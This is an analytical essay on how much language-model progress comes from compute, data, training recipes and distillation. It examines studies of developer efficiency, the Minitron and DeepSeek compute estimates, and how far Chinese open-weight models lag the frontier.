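Scale dependence doesn't explain all of the gains. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold efficiency gain each year would make the later model's training recipe about a million times more efficient. Epoch AI doubts this because the two networks are so similar. Models also improved in a year when training compute barely grew, and gains that appear only with more compute can't explain that improvement.

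AI researcher Beren Millidge thinks most "algorithmic" progress is really progress in data, and Epoch AI credits him with the best argument for this explanation. Developers once trained models on barely sorted web pages. They now use heavily processed and often machine-written text, chosen to teach the tasks they want models to do well. They also pay a lot for data. Surge AI, which sells human-made training data, had more than $1 billion in revenue in 2025. Microsoft's small Phi models, which were trained largely on synthetic text, show how much such data can improve a model without making it bigger.

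Distillation, which trains a small model on a large one's outputs, can greatly reduce training compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT with 3% of its training compute. But that 3% leaves out the compute used to train BERT, so the multiplier from distillation includes some compute that someone else has already used. Distillation is also much better for reaching an existing level of ability with less compute than for going beyond it, which is another reason to expect a high figure from MIRI's method.

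Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured how much better data and better model recipes each contributed. They took a public model recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of recipe and dataset with up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest budget, six years of improvement in data had the same effect as using 12 times the compute, while six years of improvement in model recipes had the same effect as using 3.7 times the compute.

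Patel and Han say that the two kinds of gain are mostly independent, because adding them explains 88% of the variation in scores. Independent gains would multiply to about 44 times, but the newest recipe and dataset together gained only about 15 times over the oldest pair, or 1.57 times a year. This looks like the overlap that Gundlach and colleagues found between components, and it means the separate figures overstate what a developer gets from having both.

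The experiment may also exaggerate the importance of data at the frontier. A small network can't store much, so careful selection helps it a lot, while a large one can learn from poorer text. A developer that filters aggressively also runs short of text and has to repeat it. Forethought cites a study which found that the benefit of filtering shrinks as compute grows, until it's best not to filter. Meanwhile, many model improvements keep a huge training run from becoming unstable or running out of memory, but don't save compute in a small one. Patel and Han accept that their method captures little of the benefit of such improvements.

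However, they tested only different selections of existing web text, not expert-written answers, synthetic text or the practice tasks that developers build for reinforcement learning. Millidge's argument about recent models relies most on these other kinds of data.

### Progress with the data held fixed

The NanoGPT speedrun, a programming contest, helps measure how much methods improve when everyone uses the same dataset. Competitors train a network the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a set loss as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Gundlach estimates in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* that the compute required has fallen by a factor of about 1.6 a year since GPT-2 appeared in 2019.

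That is very close to the 1.58 times a year that his earlier study implies for models trained with 10^18 FLOP. Gundlach suspects that the agreement is partly luck. For 2019 to 2023, the only years both measurements cover, the study predicts a total gain of 2.85 times, but the speedrun implies 6.77 times. Contestants also use tricks that work only at one model size, and the contest can't measure improvements that need larger models.

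Gundlach became less convinced that data explains most progress. A later replication of the largest GPT-2 matched its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of completing everyday descriptions, with fewer than 30 billion training tokens. The original may have used about 100 billion, but its training repeated a small dataset many times. Part of the saving therefore came from having enough new text, and he suspects that better text alone gave only a two- to fourfold saving.

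He finds the data explanation more convincing for specialised tests such as FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. This distinction helps explain the larger disagreement. Ho's 2024 study measured how well models predict text, and data aimed at exam questions does little to improve that, so scale-dependent methods better explain the study's factor of 3. Epoch AI's 10 and MIRI's 16 to 60 rely much more on benchmark scores, which targeted data can raise quickly. The estimates don't separate real improvement from better preparation for the test.

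### What should count as progress?

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026) doubts that there is a single yearly rate to measure. He thinks improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, beyond a well-tuned transformer, amount to less than a tenfold gain, or about 30% a year. He puts methods for handling longer texts, better use of chips, better data and new kinds of training such as RL in separate categories because they don't all grow in the same way. Chip utilisation, for example, can't exceed 100%.

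Byrnes applies this to a 2025 guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the multiplier was growing about fourfold a year. Over seven years, that would be a gain of about 16,000 times, which Byrnes finds unbelievable. He suspects double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, and the extra communication between them lowers utilisation from 60% to 40%. If its engineers then bring utilisation back up to 60%, someone could call that a 1.5-fold improvement in software. But it only allows the new chips to work as well as the old ones did, and the company has already counted the new chips as extra compute.

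Byrnes admits he has never trained a language model, whereas Amodei has done so for years. Amodei's figure was also a guess about the rate in 2025, and earlier rates may have been lower. Commenters listed many methods from recent Chinese models that the study by Gundlach and colleagues hadn't tested, including Muon, an optimiser that one commenter estimated gives a gain of about 2 times on its own. Gundlach replied that the study covered only inventions up to mid-2023. Byrnes raised his guess for the core algorithm from 3–5 times to 10 times.

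Another commenter argued that RL belongs in the multiplier because it lets a small model match a much larger one trained without RL. This works only for tasks the larger model could already do.

Byrnes also applied his categories to Karpathy's nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks and costs about $73 to train. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, so the cost has fallen by a factor of about 600 in seven years. Byrnes suggests that this could be a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from better use of chips and 8 from better data.

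The split is a guess, but if it is roughly right, software and data together cut the cost of training a model equal to GPT-2 by a factor of about 100, and hardware cut it by a factor of only 6. The calculation is possible because GPT-2 exists and someone can train its equal today. No such comparison exists for GPT-6 Astra, because nobody has scaled a 2019 training recipe far enough to find out whether it could ever match that model.

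## How much do developers differ when compute is equal?

Whitfill objected that the yearly estimates of software progress treat all developers at a given date as equally skilled. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) dropped that assumption and estimated how efficiently each of ten large developers turned compute into benchmark scores. They call a company's advantage at equal compute its "secret sauce", which could come from better data, fine-tuning or engineering, or from learning from a stronger model.

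Mertens and colleagues' dataset covers 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, each with a score on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to the MMLU exam questions. Most scores come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which the company Hugging Face ran for open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download). They calculated training compute as C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Developers of closed models rarely publish either number, so for 16 models the study relies on outside estimates from *Models Table*, a list kept by the website LifeArchitect.ai.

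### Separating compute from skill

A score can't rise above 100%, so a straight line describes scores badly over a wide range of compute. Mertens and colleagues therefore subtracted the marks a model would get by guessing and converted the rest into log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 73% has about 1 and 88% has about 2. The choice builds on Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), who found in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* that ability rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute within a family of models that share a recipe.

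Mertens and colleagues then fitted this equation to all 809 models at once:

log-odds = constant + 0.789 × log10(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

- The period effect is the same for every model released in one of three periods, each lasting nine months to a year. It captures progress that the whole field shares.
- The developer effect is the same for all of one company's models. It captures the secret sauce.
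- The model effect is whatever remains, so it also absorbs luck and errors in the data.

Ten times the compute adds 0.789 to the log-odds, which would raise a 30% score to 49%, or an 80% score to 90%. If two models come from the same period and used the same compute, any difference in their scores can come only from the developer and model effects.

These effects are easier to understand as amounts of compute. Multiplying compute by M adds 0.789 × log10(M) to the log-odds, so an effect is worth as much as multiplying compute by:

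M = 10^(effect/0.789)

A developer in the first period, which ended in September 2023, would have needed about 7.5 times the compute to match a similar model from the last period, July 2024 to March 2025. The last period's effect relative to the first is 0.692. Dividing that by 0.789 gives 0.877, and 10^0.877 is about 7.5.

The effect for the middle period is 0.702, though, so all of this shared progress came before mid-2024. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. For each amount of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that only the best 2% of models exceed. That score barely changed on MMLU-Pro between mid-2024 and March 2025, but it rose over time on hard maths problems. They used much of the same leaderboard data, so their result is more a check on the method than independent evidence.

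### Ten developers compared

The developer effects compare each company with a group of small developers. DeepSeek's effect is 0.282, which converts to 10^(0.282/0.789), or about 2.3. Microsoft's is 1.407, which converts to about 60. The other figures follow in the same way:

| Developer | Effect on log-odds | Compute factor, relative to small developers | Distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
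| DeepSeek | 0.282 | 2.3 | No |
| Meta | 0.535 | 4.8 | Weakly |
| Google | 0.627 | 6.2 | Yes |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 0.667 | 7.0 | Yes |
| Anthropic | 0.740 | 8.7 | No |
| OpenAI | 0.805 | 10.5 | No |
| xAI | 0.890 | 13 | No |
| 01.AI | 1.071 | 23 | Yes |
| Microsoft | 1.407 | 61 | Yes |
| Nvidia | 1.412 | 62 | Yes |

OpenAI's factor is 2.2 times Meta's, so with equal compute OpenAI would score about 75% where Meta scored 70%, a real but not enormous difference. Training compute at the frontier is growing about fivefold a year, and at that rate Meta could make up the gap in about six months.

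However, the estimated effects for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the companies people are most curious about, are not statistically significant. The range within two standard errors of OpenAI's estimate runs from about a fifth of the small developers' efficiency to about 600 times it. Mertens and colleagues normally required more than three models to estimate a separate effect for a developer, but waived this rule for these three companies because their models are so well known.

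The small developers are also an odd baseline. The 770 leaderboard models with known training data build on only 211 base models. If a small company fine-tunes Meta's Llama, the study counts the result as a small developer's model, although it inherits much of Meta's training recipe. Meta's factor of 4.8 therefore doesn't show how large its advantage would be over a small team that trained a model from scratch.

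A separate regression on the 61 largest models from the ten big developers avoids this problem. In that group, ten times the compute adds 0.467 to the log-odds instead of 0.789, so converting log-odds gaps into differences in efficiency requires the lower figure. xAI was about 7 times as efficient as DeepSeek, OpenAI about 4 times and Anthropic about 2.4 times. Google was about as efficient as DeepSeek, and Meta about a seventh as efficient. xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek differ by at most 0.4 in log-odds, and each company's estimate has a standard error of 0.2 to 0.35, so the order of these five is uncertain.

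### Models from the same developer

The differences within companies are at least as striking. Among the ten large developers, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency did as well as models at the 10th percentile would have done with 41 times the compute. That gap remains after the regression removes the average effects of developer and period. If the spread is roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, two models picked at random would typically differ in efficiency by a factor of about 4.

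Some of this spread comes from developers' deliberate choices. A company that trains a model for programming gives up some performance on general exam questions, which counts as inefficiency in the regression. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, the same spread is 186-fold, probably because some developers focused on maths and others didn't. Improvements to a company's recipe also contribute to the spread, because the regression has a single effect for each developer over the whole two and a half years.

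Still, a factor of 41 makes it hard to treat a company's skill as fixed. Who trained a model predicts its efficiency less well than one might expect, and a developer whose models are efficient on average can produce an inefficient one.

### What does "80 to 90%" mean?

The study's best-known result is that compute explains 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier. MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026), from the project where two of the study's researchers work, attributes this share to "scale alone". But the calculation doesn't show that any team with enough chips would get most of the way to the best model's performance.

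Mertens and colleagues made two calculations of this kind. One splits the variation among models by cause, but the causes overlap. Good developers also tend to buy more compute, so some of the variation could be credited to either the developer or its compute. The researchers therefore used a Shapley decomposition, which adds the causes to the equation in every possible order and averages each one's contribution.

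Suppose compute alone explains 40% of the variation, developers alone explain 30%, and both together explain 50%. Compute contributes 40 points if it is counted first and 20 if it is counted second, for an average of 30. Developers contribute 30 or 10 points, for an average of 20. The two averages add up to the 50% that both explain together.

Across all 809 models, compute accounts for 32% of the variation and model effects for 47%. Among the 122 models from the ten large developers, compute accounts for 45% and model effects for 36%. Developers account for 14 to 18% in these two samples, and for up to 34% when the large developers' models are split by size. Shared progress never accounts for more than 10%.

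These shares depend on how much compute varies in the sample. Models at the 95th percentile used 1,321 times as much compute as models at the 5th, so compute could explain a lot of the differences between models. If every model in the sample had used 10^26 FLOP, compute's share would be zero, even if each extra FLOP helped as much as before. The developers' compute factors are therefore more useful than the shares for judging what would happen if every team had ample compute.

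The 80 to 90% comes from the other calculation, which adds up the terms of the equation for a single top model. Compute's share was 77% for Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, and 88% for GPT-4.5, the best of the last. The calculation has to measure compute from some starting point, and the published shares are consistent with one of about 10^18 FLOP, far below any serious modern training run. The share depends on this starting point, and no choice is the correct one. Starting from 10^23 FLOP instead would reduce the 88% to about 78%.

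### From Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5

Comparing the two models directly avoids the problem, because the starting point cancels out. Llama 2 70B scored 30.2% and GPT-4.5 scored 84.6%, a rise of 2.5 in log-odds. The study divides it as follows:

| Source of the change | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Developer (OpenAI instead of Meta) | +0.3 |
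| Model effect | −1.3 |
| Total | +2.5 |

The parts add up to 2.6 because of rounding. On this account, extra compute alone would have raised Llama 2 70B's score to about 89%, which is higher than GPT-4.5's actual score. The negative model effect means GPT-4.5 did poorly for its compute compared with OpenAI's other models, while Llama 2 70B did well for its compute compared with Meta's.

The result depends heavily on GPT-4.5's compute, which OpenAI has never published. The study uses 10^27.6 FLOP, or about 4 × 10^27. *Models Table* lists GPT-4.5 at 5.4 trillion parameters. A model of that size would need about 120 trillion training tokens to use that much compute, about six times the 20 trillion that LeCun gives for a typical large model.

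Epoch AI's figures are much lower. The largest training run it knew of was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and Grok 4 came out after GPT-4.5. In its list of large models, Epoch AI speculates that Claude Opus 4 used 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP and that GPT-4.5 may have used a similar amount.

The slope matters as well. The 0.789 comes from a sample with many small models, while Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5 are both large. This is how much of the 2.5 comes from compute under different assumptions:

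| Compute assumed for GPT-4.5 | With a slope of 0.789 (all models) | With a slope of 0.467 (large models) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10^27 FLOP (the study) | +2.9 | +1.7 |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP (Epoch AI's largest known run) | +2.2 | +1.3 |
| 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP (comparable to Claude Opus 4) | +1.8 | +1.1 |

Compute therefore accounts for between a bit under half of the improvement and more than all of it. The calculation holds each slope fixed, but a lower compute estimate for GPT-4.5 would change the fitted slopes, probably making them steeper. If GPT-4.5 used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, its model effect would also shrink from −1.3 to about −0.6 under the original slope, so much of its apparent inefficiency may come from an overestimate of its compute.

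Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates for closed models are very uncertain, so they repeat the analysis without the 16 models that depend on those estimates. They report that compute is still the main source of progress at the frontier. The best remaining model, DeepSeek V3, scored 73.2%. Compute contributes +1.5 to its improvement over Llama 2 70B, shared progress +0.7, the developer −0.3 and the model effect −0.7.

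This check has its own problems. The published total is +2.5, but the parts add up to +1.2, and the two scores imply +1.8. The study also puts DeepSeek V3's training compute at 10^25.8 FLOP, which matches a calculation using all of its roughly 680 billion parameters for each of about 15 trillion tokens. But DeepSeek V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion parameters per token, so it needed about 18 times less compute. With the corrected figure of around 10^24.5 FLOP, extra compute would contribute only about +0.5 of the +1.8, and most of the improvement would come from a better recipe.

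The same overcount makes DeepSeek look less efficient than it was, which may be why it comes last among the ten developers. The overcount could affect other mixture-of-experts models too, because *Models Table* has a policy of counting all of a model's parameters. Correcting every such model might change the slope and the developer effects considerably, so the corrected figure for DeepSeek V3 is only a rough guide.

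### Small models with expensive parents

The study finds the largest efficiency gains among small models. In early 2023, the smallest model from a large developer that scored at least 15% was Google's Flan UL2, which used 10^23.1 FLOP. By the end of the period it was Nvidia's Minitron 4B, which used 10^21.4 FLOP, about 50 times less. The study attributes a gain of 0.8 in log-odds to the developer and 0.7 to shared progress, which together offset the 1.4 lost to lower compute. With small developers included, the reduction in compute is about 8,000-fold.

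Minitron 4B has 4.2 billion parameters, and Nvidia trained it on 94 billion tokens. The formula 6ND then gives 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP, exactly the study's figure. But Nvidia didn't train the model from scratch. *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (Muralidharan, Sreenivas et al., 2024) describes how Nvidia started from a model with 15.6 billion parameters, trained on 8 trillion tokens, removed the parts that contributed least (pruning), and retrained the smaller network by distillation from the original.

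By the same formula, the parent model took about 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP, more than 300 times as much as Minitron 4B. If the parent's compute is included, Minitron 4B used about six times as much compute as Flan UL2, rather than one-fiftieth as much.

Even the retraining took more compute than the study counts. In distillation, the parent model has to process the same text so that the smaller model can imitate its predictions. If the 15.6-billion-parameter parent did this for all 94 billion tokens, at two operations per parameter for each token, it used another 2.9 × 10^21 FLOP, more than the smaller model's own training took.

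An Nvidia experiment shows how much a pruned model benefits from its parent's training. Muralidharan and colleagues cut the parent down to about 8 billion parameters in four ways and retrained each version on 1.8 billion tokens. The four versions ended with losses between 2.05 and 2.16, while a model of similar size that started from random weights had a loss of 3.95 after the same training.

Counting all of the parent's training compute against one small model is too harsh, though, because Nvidia can use the parent as a product and prune several models from it. The fairest figure is probably Nvidia's own for the whole family of three models, with 15, 8 and 4 billion parameters. Training all three from scratch would have taken only 1.8 times as much compute as training the largest and pruning it to make the other two, even though each pruned model needed up to 40 times fewer training tokens.

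Microsoft's factor of 60 may have a similar explanation. The formula leaves out the compute that other models used to write the synthetic text for the company's small Phi models. Mertens and colleagues explicitly include "teacher models" in their definition of secret sauce. The highest factors in the table therefore partly reflect access to a larger model, which a rival with enough compute could train itself.

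### Skill or exam preparation?

A developer can also appear efficient because it prepared its models for the test. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) distinguishes this from cheating. Putting many exam-style questions into the training data doesn't leak the answers, but models trained this way will do better on exams than equally capable models that rarely saw such questions.

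Their remedy is to give every model the same practice on the task before testing it. On MMLU, newer models at first seemed to use compute better than older ones. After the adjustment, old and new models followed the same scaling law, according to a summary by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. If the same is true of MMLU-Pro, some of the 7.5-fold shared progress and some of the differences between developers come from better preparation for the test.

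The adjustment isn't perfect, because the result can depend on the practice material. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) points out that MMLU's official training questions focus on reading comprehension, while its test covers general knowledge. Mertens and colleagues didn't adjust for preparation, but they repeated their analysis with MATH Level 5. On that test, compute explains 73 to 75% of the top models' performance, and shared progress is equivalent to 11 times the compute instead of 7.5. The results are therefore less likely to be peculiar to one exam, although developers prepare their models for maths tests too.

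### How sturdy is the equation?

Mertens and colleagues also checked whether their results depended on the equation they chose. Companies released their best models at different times, so dividing time into only three periods could make good timing look like skill. When they tried separate effects for each quarter and a smooth trend over months, the developer effects stayed similar. The effects also changed little when they used a different shape for the curve relating scores to compute, or added IBM, Mistral or Tencent to the list of large developers.

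A harder problem is that the equation gives every developer the same slope. It builds on work by Ruan and colleagues, who gave each model family its own slope. If some training recipes gain more from added compute than others, no single factor can describe the gap between two companies. The slope is 1.096 for the large developers' smaller models and 0.467 for their larger ones, which suggests that the common slope is a rough average. Some of that drop could also come from overestimating the compute used for the larger models.

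The slope rose from 0.64 in the study's first period to 0.77 and then 0.80, but the increases are not statistically significant. If the field had adopted scale-dependent improvements, the slope would have become steeper, so the lack of a significant increase is weak evidence against them. The study had too few models per company to check whether the developer effects changed over time.

### Dominance and sufficiency

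For ordinary language models up to early 2025, the study moderately supports the dominance claim. Compute contributed most to the best models' progress under most assumptions, and the top models' compute grew far more than any plausible difference in skill between large developers. The support is weaker for open-weight models if DeepSeek V3's compute is corrected, and weaker still for later models. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because their data don't cover the compute these models use while reasoning. When they included these models, progress at the frontier depended less on scale, though scale was still the largest factor.

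The regression is also observational. Companies with larger budgets can spend more on data and trial runs, and they usually improve both as they scale up. The developer effect removes only a company's average advantage, so if its recipe improved as its budget grew, the estimated effect of compute includes some of that improvement.

The study can't support the claim that compute is enough, because part of that claim is built into its equation. A straight line in log-odds never levels off, so the predicted score approaches 100% as compute grows. On the fitted slope, going from GPT-4.5's 84.6% to 99% would take about 4,600 times the compute. Zhang and colleagues used a curve that can level off below 100%, and they found that on some tasks the best attainable score soon reaches a stable ceiling. Even a score of 99% on MMLU-Pro would show only that a model can answer exam questions.

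## Can a developer with less compute keep up, and can one with more fall behind?

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's o1 on some benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and guesses that o1 took about 4 × 10^25. If so, DeepSeek nearly caught up with OpenAI on those benchmarks using about a tenth of the training compute.

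Several gaps weaken the comparison. OpenAI has never published o1's compute, so the figure for o1 is a guess, which assumes that the company built o1 on GPT-4o and used little compute for the later training. R1's figure covers only the finished model, not DeepSeek's trial runs. OpenAI had also announced o1 four months before R1 came out, so DeepSeek already knew that the approach worked.

DeepSeek's R1 didn't fully match OpenAI's first reasoning model. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) tested both companies' models on a set of reasoning tests and scored them on a scale where the best model of the period gets 100. R1 was 12.1 points behind OpenAI's model, and DeepSeek closed that gap only with an updated R1 in May 2025.

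### Three ways to make up for less compute

Anson Ho asks in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) whether a developer can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute by being more efficient. Some developers face a gap that large, since Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

A developer with less compute could try to keep up by inventing better methods faster than its rivals, copying their methods, or training on their models' outputs. Ho judges each route by whether it helps the developer with less compute more than the one with more. If a new method makes everyone's training twice as efficient, for example, a developer with a tenth of a rival's compute still has a tenth of the rival's effective compute.

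Ho doubts that poorer developers innovate faster than richer ones. Richer developers can run more experiments, and they gain more from methods that work best at large scale. They also pay better. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, a twofold difference even after adjusting for prices. But poorer developers have able researchers too, and DeepSeek devised a form of attention that needs less memory and an RL algorithm that needs less compute. A shortage of chips may also push poorer developers to try risky ideas, while a richer developer loses more money if such an idea ruins a huge training run.

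He adds that modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI or Google. He concedes that inventing them may not have required much compute, in which case hiring may explain these companies' success better than compute does.

Developers do copy each other's advances. When DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, it described the design only roughly. Within about seven months, a small academic team had built something similar, RoseTTAFold. It scored 80.3% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2, and by Ho's estimate it used about half as much compute.

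But richer developers also copy poorer ones. They read the papers that poorer developers publish, and open-weight models are especially easy to learn from. Copying also takes time. Even a developer that understood a rival's new method on the day of release would need perhaps three months for a training run, during which the rival would keep improving. Ho therefore doubts that copying methods can make up for anything like a tenfold gap in compute.

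### Training on a rival's answers

Distillation passes Ho's test more easily, because a developer behind the frontier has a stronger model to learn from and the leader doesn't. His evidence includes Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which DeepSeek trained on outputs from R1. The distilled models needed several times less pretraining compute for a given score on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and at least a hundred times less on the MATH competition problems.

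The smallest model distilled from R1, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 83.9% on MATH, not very far below R1's 97.3%. On GPQA Diamond it scored only 33.8%, compared with 71.5% for R1 and 25% for random guessing. This gap between the two tests suggests that some skills transfer much better than others.

The savings look smaller when a model has to keep a broad range of abilities. Olmo 3, an open model, outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Its developers combined distillation with other improvements, so sixfold is an upper limit on distillation's contribution. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled from. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, although the smaller model does clearly worse on some benchmarks. Ho guesses, with little confidence, that distillation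 shrinks a tenfold compute gap severalfold but doesn't close it.

Distillation doesn't take much data. DeepSeek used only about 4 billion tokens to train the Qwen models. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. MiniMax alone may have collected 100 billion tokens, if its alleged 10 million exchanges averaged 10,000 tokens each.

Still, distillation may be getting less useful. In the July 2026 podcast *Open models recap*, Lambert and Brand explain that developers mainly use a rival's worked answers to teach a model the right habits before RL starts. A developer could also ask a rival's model to grade attempts during RL, but a large run may involve 20 to 40 million attempts, so this would be very slow and expensive.

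The strongest model isn't always the best teacher. According to Lambert and Brand, the best open dataset of worked reasoning still comes from QwQ-32B, an old Alibaba model, and researchers who tried stronger teachers have had trouble beating it. They also argue that if distillation were enough, anyone could match the best open models by training on their answers. Both oppose legal limits on distillation, so they have some reason to play down how much it helps, but the cost of grading millions of attempts is a real obstacle.

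### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2

Ho published his analysis in April 2026. By the end of July, two Chinese open-weight models had provided a harder test of it than R1 did.

The more famous one is Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding (building the visible part of a website or app). People compared the results side by side, and K3 scored 1,679 to Fable 5's 1,631.

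K3 did much worse at hard maths. The Decoder reports that it scored about 39% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, where some models from OpenAI and Anthropic scored close to 90%. K3 came second to Fable 5 on a private test of office work in Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026), but it took nearly an hour per task and cost more to run than Anthropic's older Opus 4.8, even though Axios describes K3 as 40% cheaper. A model with a lower price per token can still cost more to run if it needs many more tokens.

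K3 would contradict Ho only if Moonshot had trained it with far less compute than its rivals used, and there is no public figure for K3's training compute. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was by far the largest open-weight model at its release. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) cites estimates of about 3 trillion for GPT-5.6, so K3 may be about as big as the models it challenged. In *On Kimi K3*, another blogger, thezvi, finds that K3's overall performance is roughly what one would expect from a Kimi model of that size.

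Moonshot may also have become less short of compute. Lambert and Brand think Chinese developers have much more compute than they had for the previous generation, from smuggled chips, data centres in countries such as Malaysia, and China's own chips. Chinese developers also have far fewer customers to serve. If one company has ten times as much compute as another but uses half of it for customers, while the smaller company uses hardly any for customers, the larger one has only about five times as much for research and training. Ho had expected export controls to keep the compute gap from narrowing much for two or three years. More chips in China would count against that forecast, but not against his view that compute decides who can compete.

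GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, is a better test because Z.ai's compute spending in 2025 was certainly less than a tenth of Anthropic's. On 70 narrow tests of cyber skills run by the UK's AI Security Institute, GLM-5.2 performed most like Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out 4.3 months earlier (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*). On an index of general ability, it was level with GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older (yaroslavvb, 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?*). Fable 5 was already well ahead of both on that index, with 60 points to GLM-5.2's 51.

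So a company with a small fraction of Anthropic's budget stayed within about half a year of it on these tests. Lambert and Brand suggest that Chinese developers get more from each dollar, perhaps because talent costs less and teams of two or three hundred people concentrate on a single model. A Moonshot engineer gave them a simpler explanation, that catching up is cheaper than advancing the frontier. This fits Ho's account, since copying and distillation both depend on another developer's earlier work.

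### How many months behind?

Estimates of the lag vary widely, even for the same model. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind, a longer lag than most other estimates give.

| Source | Models compared with the frontier | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, January to May 2026 | 4 (6 on a stricter test) |
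| Epoch AI | Best Chinese models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 on average (range 4 to 14) |
| AI Security Institute, quoted by Clark | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber tests | 4 to 7 (6 to 10 in most of 2025) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, unofficial Epoch Capabilities Index | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 1.2 to 1.6 |

The last two rows differ because the indexes measure different things. More than half of the Artificial Analysis index comes from short coding problems and tasks for AI agents, which are K3's strengths. The Epoch Capabilities Index measures general ability and accounts for how hard each benchmark is.

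Epoch AI uses a lenient test to measure how far open models lag behind the leading model. For each day, its analysts take the best open model and find the last date when the leading model was not significantly better. An open model counts as caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of resampled versions of the data. If it must score higher outright, the lag rises from four months to six. The open models were also eight points behind on average. That is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which took OpenAI eight and a half months to cover.

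The Chinese average is longer partly because it goes back to 2023. No Chinese model surpassed GPT-4 until May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4's release. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the two figures mostly describe the same developers in different years and on different tests.

These figures may understate the real lags. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers prepare them more heavily for the public ones. Leading companies also delay releasing their models. Anthropic's staff, for example, had access to Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before its limited release. scaling01 projected that Chinese models would take roughly nine to eleven months to match Mythos Preview.

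The lag seems to be shrinking in some areas. Cloutier and colleagues divide recent history into periods of early scaling, reasoning and agents, and find that in each period open models took about half as long to match the first leading model as in the one before. In the latest period, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six. The trend has three points, and Cloutier and colleagues chose the periods and benchmarks. They still prefer Fable 5 for daily work, although Kimi K3 scores higher on their own tests.

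A developer with much less compute can still be only a few months behind the frontier. Suppose the frontier's effective compute grows 50-fold a year, fivefold from bigger training runs and tenfold from better methods, in line with Epoch AI's rough estimates. At that rate, it grows nearly fourfold in four months and about tenfold in seven. A developer with equally good methods but a tenth of the training compute would therefore be about seven months behind.

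On these figures, the average Chinese lag of seven months is no evidence that Chinese developers had overcome a tenfold compute handicap. The open-model lag of four to six months in 2026 would mean that they had overcome part of it, as Ho expects. But if recipes improve only twofold a year, the bottom of Epoch AI's range, a tenfold handicap would set a developer back a full year, and a seven-month lag would look much more impressive.

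### Whose compute counts?

Developers that fell behind despite having more compute are hard to identify, because the companies that own the most chips don't use all of them for frontier models.

According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Google had the most AI compute at the end of 2025, largely because it designs its own chips. It owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world's total. Meta owned 2.3 million, and OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million.

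But about half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and its laboratory, Google DeepMind, shares the rest with products such as recommendation systems. In mid-2025, Meta used about half of its compute to choose which posts and adverts to show users. Epoch AI's analyst isn't sure that Google DeepMind had more compute than OpenAI, and thinks Meta's AI laboratory probably had less.

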